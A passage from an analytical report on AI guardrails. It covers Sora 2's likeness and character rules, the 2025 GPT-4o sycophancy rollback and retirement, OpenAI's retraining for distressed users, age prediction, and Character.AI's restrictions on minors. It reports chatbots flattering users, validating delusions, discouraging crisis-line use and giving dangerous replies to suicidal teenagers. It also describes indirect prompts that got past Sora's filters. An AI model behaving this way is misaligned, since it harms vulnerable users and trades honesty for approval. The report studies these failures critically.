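
Some users also found ways around the rule on living people in the first hours after launch, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In the best-known case, the face and voice of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston appeared in some Sora 2 videos without his consent.

Cranston alerted the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the actor, the union, OpenAI and Hollywood's talent agencies issued a joint statement, and OpenAI agreed to work with the union and the agencies on guardrails against unauthorised copies, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. According to the text published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI had required people to opt in from the beginning and regretted the "unintentional generations". OpenAI therefore kept its policy and tightened enforcement. If the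 tightening was substantial, the likeness rule was partly retrofitted.

Hollywood does not seem to have trusted the original rule. Earlier that month, two of the largest agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had opted their clients out of Sora 2, according to *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Under an opt-in rule, living performers should not have needed to opt out to protect their faces.

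An outside test found a gap in the likeness rule that OpenAI appears to have closed within days. On 10 October analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked for a video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Sora 2 refused requests that named him but produced a lookalike when the analysts described his role instead. On 15 and 16 October the analysts tried the same description from several accounts, and it no longer worked, nor did descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, according to Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*. Their headline result is that Sora 2 made convincing videos for 16 of 20 false news claims, but they left out claims centred on named officials, so it does not test the likeness rule.

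The fix was incomplete. When 404 Media tested the character filter, an indirect request also produced a close lookalike of the streamer Hasan Piker, with similar hair, glasses and voice but a slightly different face. Whether this breaks a rule against using a real person's likeness again depends on how much resemblance the rule allows.

### The dead

OpenAI gave dead people less protection than living ones. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. delivering altered versions of his "I Have a Dream" speech and Michael Jackson stealing someone's chicken nuggets. Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, begged fans to stop sending her videos of her father, MPR News reported.

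King's daughter, Bernice King, also objected, and by 17 October OpenAI had paused all videos of her father. In a joint statement with the estate, the company said there were free speech interests in showing historical figures but that families should ultimately control how a likeness is used. Representatives of other estates could ask OpenAI to block videos of a person. This opt-out rule was much like the one OpenAI had given up for cartoon characters two weeks earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted it was unclear who counted as a historical figure and whether each family would have to apply separately.

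Enforcing such a rule is easier than blocking every copyrighted character, because OpenAI only has to recognise the people on a list. The rule also leaves everyone else available for use in videos. 404 Media's reporter later scrolled through the feed for 30 seconds and saw many videos of Tupac Shakur, Kobe Bryant and other dead stars rapping. The reporter thought the filters should probably have caught these, but if the estates had not asked for a block, OpenAI's rule may well have allowed them.

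Later accounts can blur the difference between OpenAI's treatment of living and dead public figures. AP (2026) wrote that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures "only after an outcry" from estates and the actors' union, but its three examples, Jackson, King and the children's television host Fred Rogers, were all dead. OpenAI had a ban covering living public figures at launch but enforced it badly.

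### Looser rules, then closure

Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed its release to beat competitors. OpenAI kept the app running and began to widen access to it.

The first large exception was to the copyright rule. Disney agreed in December to license hundreds of characters to OpenAI for three years and to invest $1 billion in the company. The deal didn't loosen the guardrail, because an opt-in rule is meant to let owners give permission.

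The change to the likeness rule went further. By 23 March 2026, users could upload photographs of real people if they attested that those people had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The company wanted to let users make videos of family and friends. It applied stricter filters to these photographs than to cameos, and even stricter ones to pictures of children.

Even so, the uploader now vouched that the person in the picture had consented. With a cameo, people had to record themselves, and they could find and delete any video that used their face. OpenAI's description of the new feature mentions no such right for people in uploaded photos, so they might never find out if an uploader lied about their consent.

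OpenAI dropped the ban on these photographs a week short of six months after it took effect. The ban had blocked every harmless family video along with the harmful ones, so on a strict reading this part of the likeness rule did not hold. There is no sign, though, that complaints forced the company to drop the ban. Cameos and the block on public figures remained. The character block had been in place for about six and a half months when the app closed, but no outside test had shown that its leak rate was low.

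OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March, the day after it published the new photograph rules. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developer version.

The reported reasons for the shutdown were mainly about computing power. OpenAI told reporters that demand for it was growing and that the Sora team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Sora had fallen from about a million users to 500,000. The Decoder article describes competition from Anthropic as the decisive pressure, because OpenAI wanted its chips for coding and business products.

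The same summary lists copyright issues and fears for OpenAI's brand among Sora's problems. Both came from what users were making, and tighter rules would have reduced them. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, which also draws on the Journal, concludes that legal liability for infringement did not prompt the closure.

The restrictions could still have contributed by driving users away, but download figures from the research firm Sensor Tower suggest they didn't do so quickly. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) gives about 4.8 million downloads in October, when OpenAI introduced the character block, and 6.1 million in November. Downloads then fell to 3.2 million in December and 1.4 million in February.

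But downloads measure new users, so they would not fall if existing users left because Pikachu was gone. OpenAI was also expanding into new markets, which should have increased downloads. Active users dropped soon after the launch, but that might have happened anyway as the novelty wore off. Competitors also had better models. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts the Pro version of Sora 2 19th in a ranking of video generators. None of these accounts lists the restrictions as a reason for closing. The restrictions may have driven some users away, but an unprofitable app that used scarce chips would have been in trouble even without them.

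### How much of the difference was timing

The comparison gives some support for setting rules early. The ban on photographs of people kept one kind of abuse largely out of Sora during its busiest months. The late block on characters did not affect the videos users had already copied to other networks. It also took away something users had enjoyed for a week, which is probably one reason they were so angry.

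However, much of the likeness rule's advantage came from having an easier task. To ban photographs of people, OpenAI only had to detect that a photograph contained a person, not identify them, and it could then exempt users who had enrolled. The equivalent rule for characters would have banned all cartoons. Text requests for famous people and famous characters are a fairer comparison, because the model had learned both and the filter had to recognise a specific person or character. In these requests, indirect wording got past both the early rule and the late one. The evidence is thin, but it gives no reason to think that an early filter lets fewer banned requests through than a late one of the same kind.

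Legal risk makes the comparison harder to interpret. Studios have money and lawyers, so a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have restricted their characters first. OpenAI did the opposite, perhaps because the characters attracted users. The Decoder argues that OpenAI could never have launched Sora under full copyright restrictions on training and output. The studios' power also helps explain why OpenAI reversed its rule within days, much faster than a private person could expect. If companies tend to set the cheap and easy rules before launch and postpone the expensive ones, early guardrails will look more effective than late ones even where timing makes no difference.

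## ChatGPT and GPT-4o: a rollback, a retrained model and a delayed retirement

In 2025, ChatGPT flattered people who had only wanted advice, went along with delusions, and sometimes gave dangerous replies to users who were thinking about suicide. In the Grok and Sora cases, users asked for something forbidden and a guardrail had to recognise the request. Most of these ChatGPT users weren't trying to get round anything, and their messages often contained nothing that a filter could sensibly block. OpenAI therefore relied mainly on changing the model, by going back to an old one, replacing it or retraining it.

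### How thumbs-up ratings led to flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its reward signals different weights, and in its account of the failure a week later, it wrote that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

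Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on the signal from users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the primary signal alone, training favours the honest answer. If users' ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer's lead is 0.2 − 0.5*w*, so training favours the flattering answer once *w* is above 0.4, even though the scores on the primary signal haven't changed.

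OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought that each of the changes might have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are more definite about the cause. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, they report that the company's teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

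Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which try a model on prepared questions before any customer uses it. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everybody else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily.

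The trial was not an independent check, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, and a model that training has pushed towards winning approval will tend to do well on those measures. In a trial of this kind, results are also averaged across users, so serious harm to a few in every thousand would hardly affect the outcome.

According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly made sycophancy part of the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found that the new version went too far in prolonging conversations and praising the user. They also report that employees set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gave its good numbers more weight than the experts' impressions, a decision it later called "the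 wrong call". A sycophancy test would have let the testers back their impressions with a number, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Users complained almost at once. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to restore the previous version, and that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap while it prepared the rollback. The episode took less than a week, partly because the fault was easy to see and make fun of.

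OpenAI also promised to change how it approves new models. It would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". Its employees called that version GG and the withdrawn one HH. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG, released in late March, was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback restores the whole of an older model, so a company can't use it to remove an unwanted behaviour while keeping newer improvements.

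GG stayed the default until August. The first signs of trouble had come in March, before HH existed, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI had no good way of knowing how common this was, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

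The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters can't tell from such cases how many others there were, or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. HH was in general use for only a few days, but the reporters describe people coming back for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer. The rollback removed HH but left hundreds of millions of people using a model with a milder form of the same problem for more than three months.

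### Taking GPT-4o away

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* treats this as a product decision, part of a plan to have the system choose a model for each question. The removal would also have worked as a safety measure, because GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

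The removal of GPT-4o lasted three days. Some users complained that OpenAI had broken their working routines, and others were grieving. One Reddit user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". By Sunday Altman had promised to bring the model back, and he called it a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people depended on them. GPT-4o returned for paying users, and OpenAI said it would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

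Some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back relied on it emotionally, and OpenAI had made the new model less validating partly for their sake. Not all of them were necessarily in danger. OpenAI (2026) wrote that some had wanted more time to move creative work to a new model. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a clinical psychologist said that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. By October OpenAI had added some protection for users who stayed with older models by sending their sensitive conversations to safer ones.

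On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of "hundreds of millions of users a day", which would mean at least 200,000 people. The share must have been higher among users who could choose GPT-4o, because free accounts did not offer it.

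Users protested again. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. This time OpenAI went ahead, having given two weeks' notice and spent months building what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models. According to OpenAI, feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Many of the remaining users were still dissatisfied, and some blamed the newer models' guardrails against the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o.

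OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. It left the model available through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, and some users were already using the API to make their own versions. This takes effort and some technical skill, so probably few people did it, but they were likely to be among those most attached to the model. Their versions would presumably lack ChatGPT's safeguards, such as the transfer of sensitive conversations to another model.

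### The retraining of October 2025

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o but still handled many difficult conversations badly. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version it had retrained for users in distress. OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations involving psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the replies of different models and advised on the approach. OpenAI used this work to train and test the model.

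One of its examples involves a user who believes aircraft are following him and putting thoughts into his head. The new model responds that it takes his fear seriously, but also that no aircraft can insert or steal thoughts. It then suggests ways to calm down and people he could talk to. Disagreeing with the belief without dismissing the person is difficult, and a filter that could only block the reply would do little to help him.

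OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the 15 August version. The percentages are the shares of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies, as graded by language models.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: statements of intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
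| Self-harm: requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The two most impressive results come from new tests, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. This made the earlier scores low, and almost any different model would probably do somewhat better on the same cases. That is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 27% to 93%, but it may explain part of it. OpenAI also used its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's idea of a good reply, not whether that idea is right.

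Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that the October model gave 39% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The automated scores work out to reductions of about 90% for delusions and 95% for emotional reliance, but these are measured against the August version of GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o. If the August version was already safer than GPT-4o, the clinicians would have found an even smaller improvement over it.

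The clinicians also disagreed with one another, with any two reaching the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. An automated score of 97% therefore can't mean that any given psychiatrist would be satisfied with 97% of the replies.

OpenAI estimated that, in actual use, replies falling short of its guides became 65% rarer in conversations about psychosis and suicide, and about 80% rarer in those about emotional reliance. These estimates are uncertain because such conversations are rare. It estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Times puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million, which would make these groups about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

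Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention two favourable outside evaluations. In October, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, while GPT-4o had only recommended a crisis line. A laboratory at MIT found significant improvement in simulated crises, though the model still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The article gives no error rates for either evaluation, so they support OpenAI's finding that the model improved, but not the size of the improvement it reported.

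The Stanford group also found that GPT-5 could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had conceded in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges, and in October it said the new model was over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A company spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI had made meaningful improvements in how the model handles them. This weakness matters because the people in the worst cases had often talked to ChatGPT for hours. A model that doesn't track how a conversation develops may treat each message as fairly harmless.

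### What happened to the gains

OpenAI replaced the October version after less than six weeks. Between November 2025 and August 2026, it published system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, for at least five successors. OpenAI had to reproduce the October results in each successor because trained behavior is specific to a model, whereas a filter can stay in place when the model behind it changes.

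It did not fully succeed at first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that the new default model scored lower than the October version on tests for delusions and emotional reliance. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 scored higher than the October version on delusions. From March 2026, the company also used a harder test, introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), in which a simulated user keeps talking and adapts to the model's replies.

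Scores from different cards are not comparable because OpenAI keeps changing the tests and the graders. For example, the August version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance in October and 69% in November, though the model had not changed. So each row below compares two models within a single card.

| System card | Models compared | Delusions and mania | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
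| November 2025 | October GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 94.4% → 88.3% | 98.6% → 94.5% | 89.3% → 90.9% (intent only) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 88.3% → 99.5% | 94.5% → 93.8% | 92.5% → 93.8% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.3 | 100% → 98.5% | 95.2% → 99.2% | 92.0% → 91.1% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 → GPT-5.5 | 100% → 99.9% | 99.5% → 96.3% | 92.4% → 91.3% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 (June) → GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% → 98.1% | 98.9% → 96.1% | 96.7% → 90.1% |

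The improvement on delusions, where the August model had been weakest, lasted. The score for emotional reliance has gone up and down a little, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that the fall in May was not statistically significant. Self-harm is the weak point. A June update to GPT-5.5 raised the score from about 85% to 97%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for Plus and Pro subscribers, lost more than half of that gain. The share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%.

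These percentages are shares of individual replies in the simulated conversations. If each reply had an independent 9.9% chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with ten replies would contain at least one that did about 65% of the time. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so the real share should be lower than 65%, though certainly higher than 9.9%. But OpenAI chose these scenarios for their difficulty, and ordinary users will see far fewer failures.

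OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the fall in the self-harm score as statistically significant. The company released the model anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in bad replies during trials with real users and would keep monitoring after launch. That decision is uncomfortably close to the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also trusted a trial over a warning. It had promised afterwards to block launches on such warnings even when trial results looked good. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 trials looked for harmful replies, while the 2025 trial largely measured whether users were pleased. But harmful replies are too rare for small trials to detect reliably. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a trial with 100,000 people would include about 150 such users. OpenAI had warned in November that such measurements have wide error bars.

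The scores also leave out much of what makes a reply good. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that they measure only whether the model violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answered every distressed user with just a crisis line number might pass, although the Stanford psychiatrists had praised GPT-5 for doing more than that.

In early April 2026, six months after the retraining, its effects were still visible in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.3. That is a better record than that of Grok's filters or Sora's character block. But the outside evaluations date from autumn 2025, so there is no independent evidence that the leak rate was low at six months.

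OpenAI was also under some pressure to loosen the model. Users had called GPT-5 cold, and in January 2026 the company promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". GPT-5.3 then gave fewer caveats and scored slightly lower on self-harm, though nothing shows that one change caused the other. Safety and fewer unnecessary refusals don't have to conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its September model handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

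The November card also casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to route conversations with people in acute distress to a reasoning model. On the test of delusions, GPT-5's reasoning version scored 47%, compared with 25% for the ordinary August model and 94% for the retrained October model. After October, sending a delusional user to that reasoning model would probably have made things worse. When it announced the retraining, OpenAI said only that sensitive conversations go to "safer models". A fallback model needs to be tested again whenever the company improves the default model.

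### Parental controls and guessing users' ages

OpenAI announced parental controls in August 2025 and launched them the following month, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. The controls let parents manage how their children use ChatGPT, and parents can get an alert if a child indicates plans for self-harm. The controls help only if a parent knows about the account and uses them, so OpenAI also wanted a system that would identify teenagers automatically.

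Age prediction is a model that uses signals about an account to estimate whether its owner is under 18. If the model estimates that they are, ChatGPT automatically switches to a more restricted version. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists some of the content this version is meant to reduce, such as gore, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Adults placed in it by mistake can confirm their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that has previously used the adult version may also be moved to the restricted one, and its owner then gets an email and a request to verify their age.

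The system was in early rollout in December 2025 and had reached most markets by late January. Its best-known error rate comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, as summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. At that rate, about 120,000 of every million teenagers with accounts would get the adult version. OpenAI keeps refining the model, so the rate may have changed since.

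This guardrail's false refusals are adults it mistakes for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teenagers' version and worried about the privacy cost of proving their age, but it isn't known how many there were. OpenAI chose to accept such mistakes when it said in *Building towards age prediction* that it would treat users as under 18 if it was unsure. A stricter threshold would catch some of the missing 12% but also send more adults to Persona. The selfie check makes this choice easier for OpenAI, because wrongly restricted adults can use it to lift the restrictions.

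For now, a teenager who gets the adult version loses some protections but still talks to a model with OpenAI's general safety training. The mistake would matter more if the adult version included erotica, which OpenAI had planned to offer in an "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. Keegan reports that people inside the company warned that minors would gain access and that users might become emotionally dependent. In August 2026 OpenAI was still using a separate safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from users.

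OpenAI published its first scores for the teenagers' rules that same month. On difficult test cases, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules 99% of the time on self-harm but only 81% of the time on eating disorders. The June version of GPT-5.5 had scored 64% on eating disorders, though OpenAI said none of the differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models was statistically significant. OpenAI built the rules into GPT-6 Astra, released in September, during the main training that followed the model's initial training. It reported better results than GPT-5.6 Sol's in all six categories.

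OpenAI tested Astra with the protections for under-18s switched on, so the results show how well the rules work for teenagers the system has identified as under 18. They don't cover teenagers it mistakes for adults or measure whether parents get an alert when they should.

### "Code Orange"

OpenAI was making ChatGPT less flattering while trying to get people to use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace its interest in usage figures to early 2023, when it hired a company to track how often people used the chatbot. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it.

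In October 2025, the same month as the retraining, ChatGPT head Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

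OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company was building ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". Wong said it pays attention to whether they return because returning shows that the product is useful. That reasoning works for somebody who comes back every day to fix spreadsheets, but a count of daily users can't distinguish them from somebody who comes back to discuss a conspiracy against them.

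Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. But it does suggest that many of the people who most need protection are among the heaviest users, whom a company with a usage target would least like to lose.

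It is harder to say whether the target weakened the guardrails. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had made more conversational, came out in November, about a month after the memo. It did slightly worse than the October model on delusions and emotional reliance, as one would expect if a warmer manner made the model more inclined to agree with users. But GPT-5.2, released in December before the memo's deadline, had the best score on delusions so far, although its score on emotional reliance did not recover. If commercial pressure was lowering the scores, it did not stop OpenAI from raising the delusions score within a month.

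### The lawsuits

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The best known came from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification* reports their allegations that the chatbot helped Adam draft a suicide note and urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it also sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, so the guardrail worked at some points in the conversation and failed at others. Adam's conversations about suicide began before the HH update, so the update's faults can't explain how they started.

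The Federal Trade Commission has also been investigating how OpenAI's chatbots may harm children and teenagers, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*.

OpenAI's system cards could help both the company and its critics. They document large improvements after October 2025, but they also show that in August 2026 the company released a model knowing that its self-harm score had fallen.

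## Character.AI: from warnings and filters to a ban on open chat for minors

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers about a year before OpenAI began guessing the ages of ChatGPT's users. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped minors from chatting freely with its chatbots. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and its app accepted users from the age of 13. Users create chatbots called characters, based on celebrities, fictional heroes or their own ideas. Other users talk to these characters, sometimes as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Users have made hundreds of millions of characters, according to the company's rules, archived in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*.

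### Warnings, filters and a model for teenagers

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide earlier that year after months of intimate conversations with its characters. Garcia argued that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

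The company had guardrails for conversations about suicide, but they worked badly. Shortly after the lawsuit, testers from the website Futurism told a character called "Angel to Dead" that they wanted help from humans. Harrison Dupré writes that it replied as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline. The testers also found many characters devoted to suicide, often described in their profiles as skilled at preventing it.

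In December 2024 the company faced a second lawsuit, from two families in Texas. They said a chatbot had suggested to one of their children that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company announced a version of its model for teenagers that month, developed over the previous month and intended to give fewer sensitive or suggestive replies. The company also said it would show a notice in certain cases when it detected language about suicide or self-harm. A notice does not change what the character writes, so the character's replies can still undermine it.

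Dataconomy (2024) adds that the company introduced classifiers for users' messages and the chatbot's replies, better reminders of how long users had spent on the app, and limits on editing what the chatbot had written. Editing matters because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. If a user rewrites a tame reply as a sexual one, the model is likely to continue as though it had written the new version.

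Teenagers also got a narrower choice of characters. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* reports that test accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 could no longer open characters from *Twilight* or *The Hunger Games*, or characters based on real people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish. An adult account could open all of them.

The restriction therefore worked for the accounts it covered. But Futurism pointed out that users could say they were over 18 when they signed up. A 14-year-old who gave a false birth date bypassed all the teenage protections and got the adult model, the adult filters and the full range of characters.

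The company later added reports for parents that cover a child's activity and time spent on the app, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Like ChatGPT's parental controls, these reports help only parents who know about the account. Dataconomy reported that parents involved in the lawsuits had said they did not know their children were using the app.

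Users could still create almost any character, and it stayed up until somebody complained. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that it kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. The reporter was an adult and may have been using the adult model, so the test is weak evidence about the teenagers' model. It does show that a user could state her age in the conversation without any effect. The company removed several characters that the Bureau had flagged, but removing characters after complaints can't keep up with the hundreds of millions online.

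In April 2025, Common Sense Media advised that no one under 18 use Character.AI. It argued that rapid changes during adolescence make teenagers more susceptible to the harms of AI companions, a concern that a stricter filter would not have addressed.

### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat, meaning free conversation with a character, by 25 November. Until then they could chat for two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. The company said its daily users averaged 70 to 80 minutes on the app, so the initial limit would have affected only the heavier users.

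In its explanation, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company mentioned questions from regulators and the press about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It did not say that it shared this worry. If the worry is right, better filters could not have solved the problem, because the harm would come from the relationship as a whole and many of the individual messages would be innocent.

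Users defeated the filters on Grok and Sora by rewording their requests, but rewording is useless once the chat function is gone. A teenager who wants to chat has to get past the age check instead. The ban withdrew the main feature only from teenagers, so for the product as a whole it was an access restriction.

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* puts the share of minors among the company's roughly 20 million monthly users at about 10%, or two million people. If the company based that share on the ages users had given, the true number was probably higher.

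Minors kept access to some features. They could reread their old chats and generate images within safety limits, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, and they could make videos and streams with characters. The main replacement for open chat was Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure format. Users pick characters and a genre, then make choices as the plot unfolds, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*. Character.AI said Stories would not reuse sensitive material from old chats.

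This format leaves much less room for a private relationship with a character, but a model can still write an unsuitable story. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the company on 8 January, alleges that Stories showed minors explicit relationships and violence.

It is not known how many teenagers took up the replacements. Futurism's *Big Changes* describes free chat as the company's longtime core offering, so the replacements may not have appealed to many teenagers.

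### Guessing who is a minor

The company could not enforce the ban with typed birth dates alone, so it built a model to estimate users' ages, based partly on the type of character a user chats with, eMarketer reports. The company combined the model with outside tools such as Persona, which also checks ages for ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

Persona handles disputed cases. According to RoboRhythms' *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out*, an adult whom the model misclassifies as a minor may have to send a selfie and, if that fails, a government identity document. If the account is still locked, staff may review the case, which can take 3 to 14 days, and the user can't chat in the meantime.

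The characters a user chooses indicate age only roughly. Many adults like *Twilight*, and a teenager who knows how the age-estimation model works can choose characters that make them seem older. A new account also has no history, so a child who signs up with a false birth date may be able to chat for a while before the model has much evidence of their age.

The model's error rates are not public, but invented ones can illustrate how many users its errors could affect. Suppose two million of 20 million users are minors, and the model recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 1.8 million minors, miss 200,000 and lock out 900,000 adults. A stricter model would lock out even more adults, who probably bring in most of the company's revenue.

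RoboRhythms also claims that a growing share of users are moving to apps that accept a typed birth date. This claim is weak evidence because RoboRhythms is an affiliate blog, which can earn commission when readers sign up for other products. The claim is also mainly about adults who don't want to verify their age, so it is little evidence of where teenagers went.

### Whether the ban kept teenagers out

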